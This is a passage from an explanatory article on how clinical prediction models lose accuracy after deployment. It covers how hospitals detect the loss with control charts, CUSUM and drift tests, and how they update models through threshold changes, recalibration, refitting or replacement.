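| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

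In its first six months, the sepsis model was already giving risks that were too extreme, although its AUC had hardly changed. This agrees with the kidney injury results, except that the sepsis model's ranking also got worse within two years. The scan-based model differed in that its clearest loss was in ranking. Sepsis made up 6.4% to 7.0% of cases throughout, so a change in its frequency is unlikely to explain the decline. Calibration worsened most where more of the inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late when the model ran.

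These are some of the best data on live systems, but they come from one author at one organisation, and outsiders cannot easily check them because the systems are anonymous. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may also have come from staff preventing the events that the models predicted.

### A language model test on later reports

The text given to language models can drift in its wording as well as in the cases it covers. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) describes models trained on radiology reports from 2017 to find neck fractures. The researchers tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, computing F1 over a moving 90-day window. Over those years, the patients' ages, the frequency of fractures, and the reports' length and vocabulary all changed.

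With ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a ready-made model on a particular task), the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged an F1 of 0.615 (standard deviation between windows 0.100), and the four-billion-parameter version averaged 0.871 (standard deviation 0.062). A training method that also used the "impression", the radiologist's summary in the report, raised the averages to 0.750 and 0.893 and reduced the variation.

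The smaller model was therefore less accurate and less steady. Averages and standard deviations do not show whether either model declined over time. Some of the variation may reflect how common fractures were in each window, since F1 depends on that. The test is also easier than it looks. The fine-tuning data were older than the test reports, but Google released the underlying model, Gemma 3, in 2025, so it had probably learned from more recent text.

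### Models that stayed accurate

Vela and colleagues saw no degradation in about one in eleven of their combinations. For some of the hospital waiting-time and weather data, errors hardly changed for several years, even though patient numbers drifted downwards and the weather varied with the seasons.

Models can also stay stable in live use. Davis, Walsh and Matheny examined LACE+, a formula that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. Vanderbilt had adjusted the formula's probabilities to local patients beforehand. For two and a half years, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions varied from month to month without a trend. It may have drifted down in the final year, but a lower ratio could mean that the model was getting worse or that the hospital was getting better at keeping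 people well. The records also miss patients who were readmitted to a different hospital.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two hospitals. Their AUCs did not change significantly over time. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but too little to affect the models' usefulness in a decision curve analysis, which weighs patients correctly selected for treatment against those selected needlessly. This is plausible because a small error in a probability matters only if it moves a patient across a treatment threshold. An independent repeat would still be useful, since the corresponding author, Rezk, works for Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital software company.

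Other reports of stability are weaker. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) tested a model on patients from successive waves of COVID-19 and concluded that it remained accurate. Its AUC in the Omicron wave was 0.74, not significantly different from that in the original patients. But on a calibration index where zero is perfect, its score rose from 0.02 in the original patients to 0.08 in the Delta wave and 0.12 in the Omicron wave. Neither rise was statistically significant, but the interval for Omicron ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the study could easily have missed a real decline in calibration.

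### Gradual, sudden and seasonal change

Slow decline is the easiest kind to extrapolate. EuroSCORE's overestimate, for instance, worsened over a decade, and someone who checked it halfway through could have guessed that it would keep worsening over the next five years.

Sudden changes give no such warning, and an operator can cause one without touching the model. VSAIL, a Vanderbilt model, predicts which patients will think about or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who did. From February 2021, the monthly median was 136. Vanderbilt had started using VSAIL on a much broader group of patients, in which such events were presumably rarer. Among patients like those in the original group, the median was only 22. Davis and colleagues found the cause by separating the two groups. Someone looking only at the combined figure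 might have retrained the model, even though its performance on the original group had barely changed.

Seasonal error can look like decay in one half of the year and recovery in the other. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and clinic waits, even though the delays and waits themselves had no visible yearly pattern. When they trained the same neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors showed a much clearer yearly cycle and reached higher peaks, presumably because the training data left out the other seasons. The result of testing such a model six months after launch would reflect both the season and the model's age.

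Some models also become erratic while their typical error stays low. In several of Vela and colleagues' combinations, the gap between the best and worst quarter of results widened with age. An operator tracking only the median error would miss the growing number of badly wrong predictions.

### Gaps in the published record

Publication bias could make degradation look either more or less common than it is. Journals may be less interested in a study that finds no degradation, but developers whose model did badly in a later year have little reason to publish that result. It is unclear from the published studies which effect is stronger. Van Calster and colleagues add that when journals require a test at a second site, authors may pick the one site where their model did well.

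The rules for including systems also affect how much degradation a study finds. Kopanitsa excluded systems that had frequent retraining or threshold changes. If owners intervene mostly when something goes wrong, this removes some of the worst cases. Hospitals may also stop recording a model's predictions once they withdraw it, so its later performance isn't measured.

Commercial products have had particularly little follow-up. Epic released its second sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The company reports that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025 and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues, who published the paper in February 2026, found no earlier outside test of the new version across several health systems. They note that health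 systems commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. Hundreds of hospitals can therefore use a product for years before anyone outside the company publishes a first measurement of its accuracy, and a second is needed to tell whether it has degraded.

### Predicting a new model's useful life

Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an implicit one. The evidence does not let anyone predict that date for a new model, because models have degraded at rates too different for an average to be useful. Kidney injury models ranked patients about equally well for nine years, while Kopanitsa's sepsis model lost 0.05 of AUC in less than two.

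A hospital model's probabilities are likely to need correction before its ranking of patients does, although the order can differ, as it did with the scan-based model. If the outcome is becoming rarer, the model will probably overestimate risk.

An operator with several years of dated records can repeat Vela and colleagues' simulation on its own model. They suggest plotting, for each model age, the share of simulated launches in which the MSE is still less than double its starting value. If 95 of 100 launches are still below that limit at three months and 70 at a year, an operator willing to accept a 5% risk of the error doubling should plan a check within three months. The operator could replace the doubling with the level of performance the task requires, and run the simulation for several kinds of model to see which lasts longest.

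A large number of runs can hide the simulation's limits. Twenty thousand launches drawn from ten years of data overlap heavily and cover only ten winters. They also include only the kinds of change that happened in those years, so a simulation on hospital records from the 2010s could not have shown how the COVID-19 pandemic would affect a model.

The models that stay in use longest are the ones people keep adjusting. In 2005, American Veterans Affairs hospitals began using a model that predicts deaths in intensive care to compare their results. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes how, over about 15 years, the model's maintainers extended it to all inpatients, added new inputs and recalibrated it every year.

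## Detecting that a model has degraded

A hospital that learns what happened to its patients can detect degradation by counting the model's mistakes. If it doesn't learn these outcomes, it has to infer the mistakes from the model's inputs and outputs, and every method for doing this depends on an assumption that can be wrong.

### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Suppose a sepsis model missed 10% of sepsis cases in testing. Each month the hospital compares the model's alerts with the patients' final diagnoses and calculates the miss rate. This rate will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. If 81 patients develop sepsis in a month, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/81}\approx0.033$, or 3.3 percentage points.

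A control chart helps separate ordinary variation from real change. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The hospital draws a line at the baseline rate and a limit on either side, commonly three standard errors away. It investigates any month when the rate falls outside these limits. For this model, the upper limit is 20%.

Such a chart catches large, sudden changes, but it compares each month with the limit separately. If the miss rate rises to 16% and stays there, the model misses 60% more cases than it did at launch. Yet only about one month in seven would exceed the 20% limit, by chance, and staff might dismiss it as a bad month.

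The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses. If $m_t$ is the miss rate in month $t$ and $\mu$ is the baseline, then

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+m_t-\mu-k),\qquad S_0=0,$$

and the rule raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds an alarm level $h$. The allowance $k$ is an amount of excess that the rule forgives each month. With an allowance of 3 points and an alarm level of 8, each month at 16% adds $16-10-3=3$ points. The sum reaches 3, then 6, then 9, so the rule fires in the third month. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a run of good months cannot build up credit that would hide a later deterioration.

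The allowance also determines which rises go undetected. If the miss rate rose only to 12%, each month would contribute −1 on average and the sum would keep returning to zero. The allowance is often set to half the smallest rise worth catching, so 3 points suits a rise of 6. Setting it therefore requires some idea of the problem in advance. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, criticize charts for patient survival for this, because most need an expected increase in the failure rate and can raise false alarms if that figure is wrong.

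A CUSUM chart can also be updated after each case. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked how often newborns had a low Apgar score, a quick rating of their condition after birth. They took baseline rates from 2001 to 2004, monitored births in 2005, and designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. This type of chart compares the probability of each outcome under the worse rate with its probability under the baseline, and adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running total. With a baseline of 10%, each bad outcome adds 0.36 and each good one subtracts 0.05. A hospital can replace the single baseline with each patient's expected risk, so that a sicker group of patients does not by itself raise an alarm.

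No single alarm level suits every hospital. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) point out that results depend strongly on the number of patients and the usual failure rate. They set each chart for one hospital and one measure, using a chosen false-alarm probability.

*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a way of auditing clinical risk models across subgroups, shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. In 48 runs covering 16 diseases, the researchers introduced a shift at the 20th of 40 windows of data. With the alarm level at four standard deviations of normal variation, CUSUM detected 41 of the shifts but also raised 59 false alarms, about one for every 10 windows without a shift. At eight standard deviations, it detected 38 shifts and raised 11 false alarms, one for every 52 such windows. The average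 delay in the runs with a detection rose from 1.5 windows to 2.9. With monthly windows, raising the alarm level would reduce false alarms from about one every ten months to one every four years, but it would miss three more of the 48 shifts and add some delay.

### False alarms from repeated checks

A statistical test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single use. If a hospital runs the test every month on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

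The same problem arises when someone repeatedly checks a growing dataset. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated sequences of up to 1,000 results with a known average and computed a standard lower bound for that average, which should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as the data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

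One fix is to divide the 10% among the checks, allowing 5% at the first, 2.5% at the second, and so on. The tenth check then gets only about 0.01%, so only overwhelming evidence would raise an alarm. Even a schedule that shrinks more slowly gives it only 0.06%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these corrections are stricter than necessary because they don't account for how much data the checks share.

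Their own test compares two bounds. Before launch, the developer uses labelled test cases to compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's error rate. After launch, software recomputes a lower bound $L_t$ on the error rate in use whenever true outcomes arrive. The method behind $L_t$ keeps it valid however often anyone looks. The software raises an alarm as soon as

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in errors that the operator will tolerate. If the true increase stays within $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever raising an alarm, over the whole deployment, is no more than a level chosen beforehand, such as 10%.

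This protection makes the test slower to react. In one simulation with 1,000 test cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas set $\varepsilon$ at 5 points, and $U$ was about 2.5 points above the error rate observed in testing. With the same margins, a model with a 10% error rate in testing would not set off the alarm until $L_t$ passed 17.5%, so a rise in its error rate to 16% would normally go unreported.

A long record of good performance can also delay the alarm. When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error since launch. If the error rate is 10% for 24 months and then 16% for six months, with equal numbers of cases each month, that average is only 11.2%. An operator can start a new test at every time point to catch late changes, but the guarantee is then that the average wait before a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ cases, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm level of each test. At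 a $\delta$ of 10%, that wait could be as short as 10 cases, so $\delta$ would have to be much smaller.

The test has the advantage of ignoring harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave altered pictures of handwritten digits to a neural network trained on clean ones, and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10%. Only shifting a digit within its frame consistently raised an alarm, though that change seems trivial to a person.

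### Degradation in subgroups

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can hide degradation in particular groups of patients. A CUSUM chart of the average can hide it too. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 40% in a group with 5% of the sepsis cases, the overall rate would rise by only 1.5 points, to 11.5%, which is within the 3-point allowance.

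A separate chart for the group solves this but takes time. With 81 sepsis cases a month, about four come from the group, too few to judge from a single month. Over a year the group has about 49 cases, and the difference between roughly 5 misses and 20 is hard to attribute to chance. Running many charts brings back the problem of repeated testing. Ten groups, each with an independent monthly test at 5%, would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of months. Sibanda and Sibanda used only two groups, first-time mothers and mothers who had given birth before.

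In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) applied a CUSUM chart to a mammography model that found 68% of positive images overall but only 51% among white patients aged 80 or over. They drew 200 batches of 1,000 images and, after the hundredth batch, raised the share from patients aged 80 or over by 30 percentage points. In a second simulation, they raised the share from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients by the same amount. The chart detected both changes quickly, with few false alarms.

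These results are probably optimistic. The dataset contained only 67 positive images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so the simulated batches reused the same few images. The chart also tracked sensitivity for all patients together. It could detect growth in a group for which the model had low sensitivity, but it might miss a drop in sensitivity within a small group whose share of patients stayed the same.

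### Testing whether the inputs have changed

When true outcomes are late or missing, operators often monitor drift instead, meaning changes in the model's inputs and predictions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and other sources, describes these changes as stand-ins for performance in such cases.

A typical test compares a reference sample, from a period when the model worked well, with a recent sample. Software turns each case into a list of numbers. For an X-ray, these might be the output of an image-compression program or the model's own predictions. The software then computes a distance between the samples. For one number, such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For many numbers at once, maximum mean discrepancy transforms the data so that differences in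 the shape of the distributions become differences in averages, which it then compares. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

Any two samples differ a little, so the test has to estimate how large a distance chance can produce. Badea and colleagues measured the distance between 200 reference X-rays and 200 recent ones. They then pooled all 400 and, 999 times, split them at random into two groups of 200 and measured the distance again. If four of the random splits had given a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value (roughly, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a distance) would be $(1+4)/(1+999)=0.005$.

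Whether a statistical test detects a change in the data depends heavily on sample size. Kore and colleagues artificially increased the proportion of chest X-rays that came from men. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however large the increase. With 4,000, it fell below the usual cut-off of 0.05 when the increase reached 40%. A large radiology provider may collect 4,000 new X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

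The test was also much more sensitive to increases in some patient groups than in others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in inpatients or in patients aged 65 and over. A hospital with an ageing population could therefore get a late warning. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. They first suspected that increases in rare groups were easier to detect, but the results for inpatients and outpatients showed the opposite.

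Input tests can run continuously too. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that applied CUSUM to the maximum mean discrepancy on two sets of COVID-19 audio data, so that small shifts could add up and trigger an alarm. Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for new labels. This is sensible as long as the hospital also labels some cases when there is no alarm.

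### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

If a model's output probabilities are well calibrated, they can be used to estimate its accuracy without knowing the true outcomes. Suppose a model processes 1,000 cases, choosing the likelier answer each time, with 95% confidence in 600 cases and 70% in the other 400. About 570 of the first group and 280 of the second should be correct, an accuracy of 85%. If in a later month it has 95% confidence in only 300 cases and 70% in the other 700, the expected number correct is 285 plus 490, and the estimated accuracy falls to 77.5%.

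The weakness is that calibration often fails first, as it did in Kopanitsa's sepsis model. If predictions made with 95% confidence are now right 85% of the time and those made with 70% confidence are right 65% of the time, the later month's accuracy is 71%, and the estimate is 6.5 points too high.

A variant estimates the error rate as the share of cases whose confidence falls below a threshold set on labelled data. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 labelled test cases, and exactly 100 of the cases have confidence below 62%. If 180 of 1,000 later cases fall below 62%, the estimated error rate is 18%. The estimate can be accurate even if the probabilities are wrong, provided that the link between low confidence and mistakes stays the same.

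Developers can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. When Badea and colleagues tried this on two chest X-ray classifiers, the second models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. They did not count this as evidence against the general approach, since a better error predictor might have explained more.

### Why no method works in general

Each of these methods uses the inputs and the outputs that the model computes from them. The same inputs can have different true outcomes in different situations.

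In the earlier hypertension example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients have readings between the old diagnostic threshold and a proposed lower one, and that a model classifies them as healthy. The model is right about all 1,000 patients if doctors keep the old threshold, but its accuracy drops to 70% if they adopt the lower one, because it is then wrong about those 300. The readings, the predictions and the model's confidence are the same in either case.

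A method that receives only those readings and predictions must therefore behave identically in both. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two worlds and the inputs have the same distribution in each, then for any alarm rule that does not use true outcomes

$$\Pr_P(\text{alarm})=\Pr_Q(\text{alarm}).$$

Because patients look alike whether the model is perfect or has failed, a rule that catches the failure 95% of the time must also raise a false alarm 95% of the time when the model is perfect. An accuracy estimate of 85% would be 15 points too low if the model is perfect and 15 points too high if it has failed, and any other estimate would be further off in one of the two cases. Collecting more patients or using a cleverer algorithm would not help, because the inputs would still look the same in both cases.

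Methods that work without outcomes assume that one of the worlds cannot occur. If the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, an operator can estimate current accuracy by reweighting old labelled cases to match the current patients. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for patients under 65 and 80% accurate for older ones. If the older group's share grows from 30% to 60%, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 86%, and the operator can calculate this from the current patients' ages alone. The method fails if the relation changes, as in the hypertension example. It also fails when new patients are unlike any in the old data, because there are no similar cases to reweight.

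Another assumption is that the outcome's frequency has changed but cases of each type look the same as before. Consider the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity from the beginning of this article. If a fraction $p$ of people have the condition, the test flags a fraction $0.1+0.8p$ of people. Under this assumption, 116 alerts per 1,000 people imply that $p$ is 2%. But the test would also produce 116 alerts, 26 correct and 90 false, if 10% of people still had the condition and its sensitivity had dropped to 26%. The alert count alone therefore can't distinguish a rarer condition from a test that misses about three-quarters of cases.

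Podkopaev and Ramdas call both assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common while mutations or partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, violating both assumptions at once. Confidence-based estimates are reliable only if calibration, or the link between confidence and error, still holds after the change. An alarm triggered by changes in the inputs indicates worse performance reliably only if the changes it detects tend to be harmful.

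Comparing the model's predictions with a random sample of true outcomes removes the ambiguity. In the hypertension example, a few dozen current diagnoses would almost certainly be enough to distinguish 100% accuracy from 70%, but detecting smaller declines requires many more human checks.

### Where input alarms and performance came apart

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies tissue images by comparing them with written descriptions such as "tumor" and "normal". The images came from five hospitals. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them showing tumours, from each of those two hospitals.

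They also computed a confidence index. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image $i$, then

$$C=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-0.5|.$$

The index is 0 when every prediction is 50% and 1 when every prediction is 0% or 100%. It needs no true outcomes.

| Compared with the reference hospitals | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, maximum mean discrepancy | about 25 times normal variation | about 25 times |
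| Input shift, Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The input tests would have flagged both hospitals, but the model's performance collapsed at only one. It improved at the other, even though that hospital's data was further from normal on the Mahalanobis measure. The confidence index matched the direction of the performance change at both hospitals.

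Still, this evidence comes from only two hospitals. The 20 batches from each came from the same pool of images, so their agreement is weak evidence about a third hospital. The index dropped by only 0.05 when AUC fell severely, so it isn't obvious where an operator should set an alarm level. The index also measures only how far predictions are from 50%, so a model that is confidently wrong scores as well as one that is confidently right.

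Badea and colleagues ran a broader comparison, altering chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their contrast, and testing two classifiers on each. A monitor on the classifiers' internal values raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations, and a monitor on their outputs did so in 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of about 3% to 7% on unaltered images. The first monitor also responds to changes that cannot affect a prediction, so its higher alarm rate does not make it better.

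A monitor on a classifier's internal numbers can miss changes that affect its outputs. In a follow-up with two other classifiers, the researchers altered the internal numbers so that the outputs shifted by a fixed amount. This monitor missed all six of these changes. A monitor on the outputs caught the four largest, which had also worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

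The best signal for predicting damage depended on how the researchers measured damage. In the main experiment, they used the average change in predicted probabilities to forecast the effect of a type of alteration that they had not used to build the forecast. Compared with assuming average damage, the typical forecasting error was less than half as large for the Brier score but 63% larger for AUC. An operator who cares about ranking patients would therefore need a different signal from one who relies on the probabilities. The two main classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance, so the exact figures may not hold for better models.

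Input alarms can also coincide with a drop in performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers switched to images from another equipment manufacturer, age group or department, a drift test detected the change and AUC fell each time. These switches were sudden and deliberate, so they should be easier to detect than a slow change in a working hospital.

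Even a finding that a model's performance held steady needs checking. Kore and colleagues found a steady AUC during COVID-19, using diagnoses that software extracted from radiologists' reports as the ground truth. They had validated the software on their own data earlier, but a change in how radiologists wrote their reports could still have made its labels less accurate.

Little of this research tests monitoring in normal use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled settings, and only nine reported tests on a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic publishing, including vendors' claims. Companies will therefore often have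 to find out for themselves how many failures a monitoring product catches.

### Tracing an alarm to its cause

A data fault, drift or chance can trigger an alarm, and the alarm alone is not enough to tell which one did. In a 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues report that software now does much of the detecting, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. They found no source that covered an entire system, from incoming data to the decisions people make, so it can be hard to trace a fault in one part from its effects in another.

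Data faults are worth checking first because they can be quick to find. A hospital can run raw records from before the alarm through its current software. If the resulting model inputs differ from the ones stored at the time, the system's data preparation has changed, such as a unit of measurement. If the inputs match but the predictions differ, someone has changed the model or the software that runs it. The remedy is to repair the fault, because a model retrained on the faulty data would fit the fault and could fail again once somebody fixed the data. Rerunning old records will not reveal a fault in the measuring equipment, so staff also need to check recent records for missing values and sudden jumps.

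An alarm is less likely to be due to chance if the problem reappears in cases that did not contribute to the alarm. An unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so a fresh random sample is better evidence than another look at the same patients. The chart's false alarm rate also matters. At *KAISEN*'s more sensitive setting, false alarms outnumbered detected shifts even though every run contained a shift. Where real shifts are rarer, an even larger share of alarms would be false. If chance is the likely explanation, the operator can reset the chart and leave the model unchanged.

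If the evidence points to drift, the next step is to find out which kind. In the age example above, overall accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86% because the share of older patients had doubled, with accuracy unchanged in both age groups. It would also have fallen to 86% if the mix of patients had stayed the same but accuracy for older patients had dropped from 80% to 65%. In the first case, the hospital may need a better model for older patients because it now sees them more often. In the second, something about older patients or their records has changed, and the model may have to relearn how their inputs relate to outcomes. Breaking the results down by age, hospital site and date would distinguish these cases. Kore and colleagues found no trustworthy automatic method of explaining drift, and they caution that statisticians dispute the use of SHAP values, a popular technique, to attribute a change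 to particular inputs.

A change in measured performance may come from the evaluation method rather than the model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers systems in which one AI model judges the work of another, for example by scoring an AI scribe's consultation notes, while clinicians check a random sample. Clinicians might find that more and more notes lack follow-up instructions while the judge's scores hold steady. The paper proposes running CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm should lead to a review of the scribe, the judge, the scoring rules and the mix of cases, since any of them could be responsible. Outcome data can also make a correct warning look wrong, because staff who act on the warning may prevent the event it predicted.

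The operator has to decide what to do with the system during the investigation. Switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs or directs urgent cases to a clinician removes a safeguard. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore recommends verifying the fallback before release, so that a safe alternative exists when an alarm sounds.

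## Deciding when and how to update a model

Once operators trace an alarm to drift, they can choose among updates that range from changing one number to replacing the whole model. Smaller updates need fewer recent cases and carry less risk, but they fix fewer kinds of faults.

### Changing the threshold

The smallest update is to change the alert threshold. If a sepsis model flags 21% of patients but nurses can respond to only 10%, the hospital can raise the threshold until the model flags 10%. It can do this without knowing which patients had sepsis, but it needs that information to choose a threshold that catches a particular share of sepsis cases, such as 80%. With 100 recent sepsis cases, its estimate of the share caught would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

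Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alerts. It doesn't change how patients are ranked, and a doctor who reads the probability still sees the wrong figure. But it can work better than retraining. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared several ways of maintaining a model on streams of cases, and the methods that moved only the threshold did best when drift made the model worse.

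### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the probabilities and leaves the rest of the model alone. If $p$ is the old probability and $p'$ the corrected one, a common formula is

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Changing $a$ raises or lowers every predicted risk, and changing $b$ spreads the risks out or pulls them together. Kopanitsa's sepsis model had a final calibration slope of 0.69. Setting $b$ to 0.69 and $a$ to zero would turn a predicted 90% into 82% and a predicted 10% into 18%.

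As long as $b$ is positive, patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUC cannot change. Recalibration could therefore correct that model's probabilities but not its worsened ranking.

Because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, fitting it takes fairly little data. If 100 patients have the event, chance typically moves that count by about 10%, so a hospital could correct a 25% overestimate with some confidence. With 25 events, chance moves the count by about 20%, nearly as much as the error. If 6% of patients have the event, it takes about 1,700 patients to see 100 events, and estimating $b$ well takes more.

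The main danger of recalibration is applying the same correction to every patient. After Vanderbilt widened the use of its suicide-risk model, for example, a correction fitted to all patients would have wrongly lowered the estimates for the original group. Recalibration also changes how many patients exceed a fixed threshold, so hospitals should recheck the number of alerts afterward.

### Refitting on recent data

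Concept drift, such as the changed link between fever and sepsis during COVID-19, requires the developer to refit some or all of the model, which takes many more cases. For regression models, *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) treats 10 to 20 events per input as a grey area and fewer than 10 as too few. A model with 30 inputs would then need 300 to 600 events, or 5,000 to 10,000 patients at a 6% event rate. Other kinds of model may need a different calculation.

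Refitting is common, but Davis and colleagues warn that it discards what the existing model captured, can overfit the recent cases, and may do no better than recalibration. They are most concerned about small health systems that refit complex models.

A model refitted only on recent cases can also get worse at older kinds of case, which researchers call forgetting. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, saw a mild form of it in simulations with records from LendingClub, an American lending company. After the data changed, a model that learned from each loan in turn was 71.5% accurate, compared with 70.2% when it was also refitted on a schedule. Dasari attributes the gap to the refits, which used a small set of recent loans and briefly discarded what the model had learned earlier. The gap is below Dasari's two-point threshold for practical significance.

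Forgetting older patterns does more harm when old conditions return. A sepsis model refitted on summer patients may do badly in the next flu season. Keeping older cases in the training data helps, unless the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, since those cases would then teach the model the old relationship. The developer can at least keep a test set of older and rarer cases and evaluate every new version on it.

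An updated model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases the old one got right. Suppose the old version is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test cases and the new one on 80. The new version may have corrected 70 of the old errors and introduced 50 of its own. Users who had learned when to distrust the old version, such as nurses, would not expect those 50. The overall improvement could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the 120 cases where only one was wrong would split about evenly between them, but a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would still occur about 8% of the time. An operator should therefore run both versions on the same cases and count the changes in each direction.

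### Adding or removing inputs

A hospital may start using a blood test that did not exist when the developer built its model. Adding the test result as an input can improve how well the model ranks patients, which recalibration cannot do. But the developer has to wait until enough patients have both a test result and a known outcome. The updated model also depends on one more measurement, which can arrive late or be reported in different units.

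Removing an input can also repair a model. Two of the models that Saelmans and colleagues reviewed, both for bloodstream infections in children with cancer, had inputs deleted after launch. This makes sense when a hospital no longer records an input reliably, though the model loses any information the input still carried.

### Continual learning

A continually learning model adjusts itself slightly after every case. In Dasari's simulations, this mattered more than any decision about when to refit. On artificial data, a continually learning model that was never refitted was 77.4% accurate after the change, compared with 65.8% for the best refitting policy with a model that stayed fixed between refits. For detecting intrusions in internet traffic records, the figures were 96.0% and 84.4%. Among continually learning models, none of 54 comparisons between refitting policies showed a practically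 significant difference.

Dasari used a simple linear model that received the true outcome immediately after each prediction. A model of ten-year cardiovascular risk could not learn this way. Continual learning also leaves operators without a fixed version to test, and a run of contaminated data can damage the model before anyone checks the model.

### Replacement and withdrawal

If no update restores performance, the operator can fit a different kind of model or buy another product. Replacing the model can fix almost any fault, but it needs as much data and testing as the original launch, and what staff have learned about how the old model behaves no longer applies.

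Withdrawing a model requires no data, but its users need a safe way to work without it. A hospital may have to withdraw a model even when a small correction would be enough. Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial models may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and that poor documentation can make an update impossible even when the licence allows it.

### Updating on a schedule or on an alarm

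An operator can update at fixed intervals or wait for an alarm. Waiting usually did worse in Dasari's 3,933 simulated runs. Each artificial stream had 10,000 cases, with a change beginning after the first 5,000. Each policy could use up to 5, 10 or 20 refits, and each new version went into use only after a delay. The table gives average accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between refits.

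| When to refit | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When the recent error rate passes a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Alarms came out ahead only when the data kept switching between two states, and that advantage was not statistically significant.

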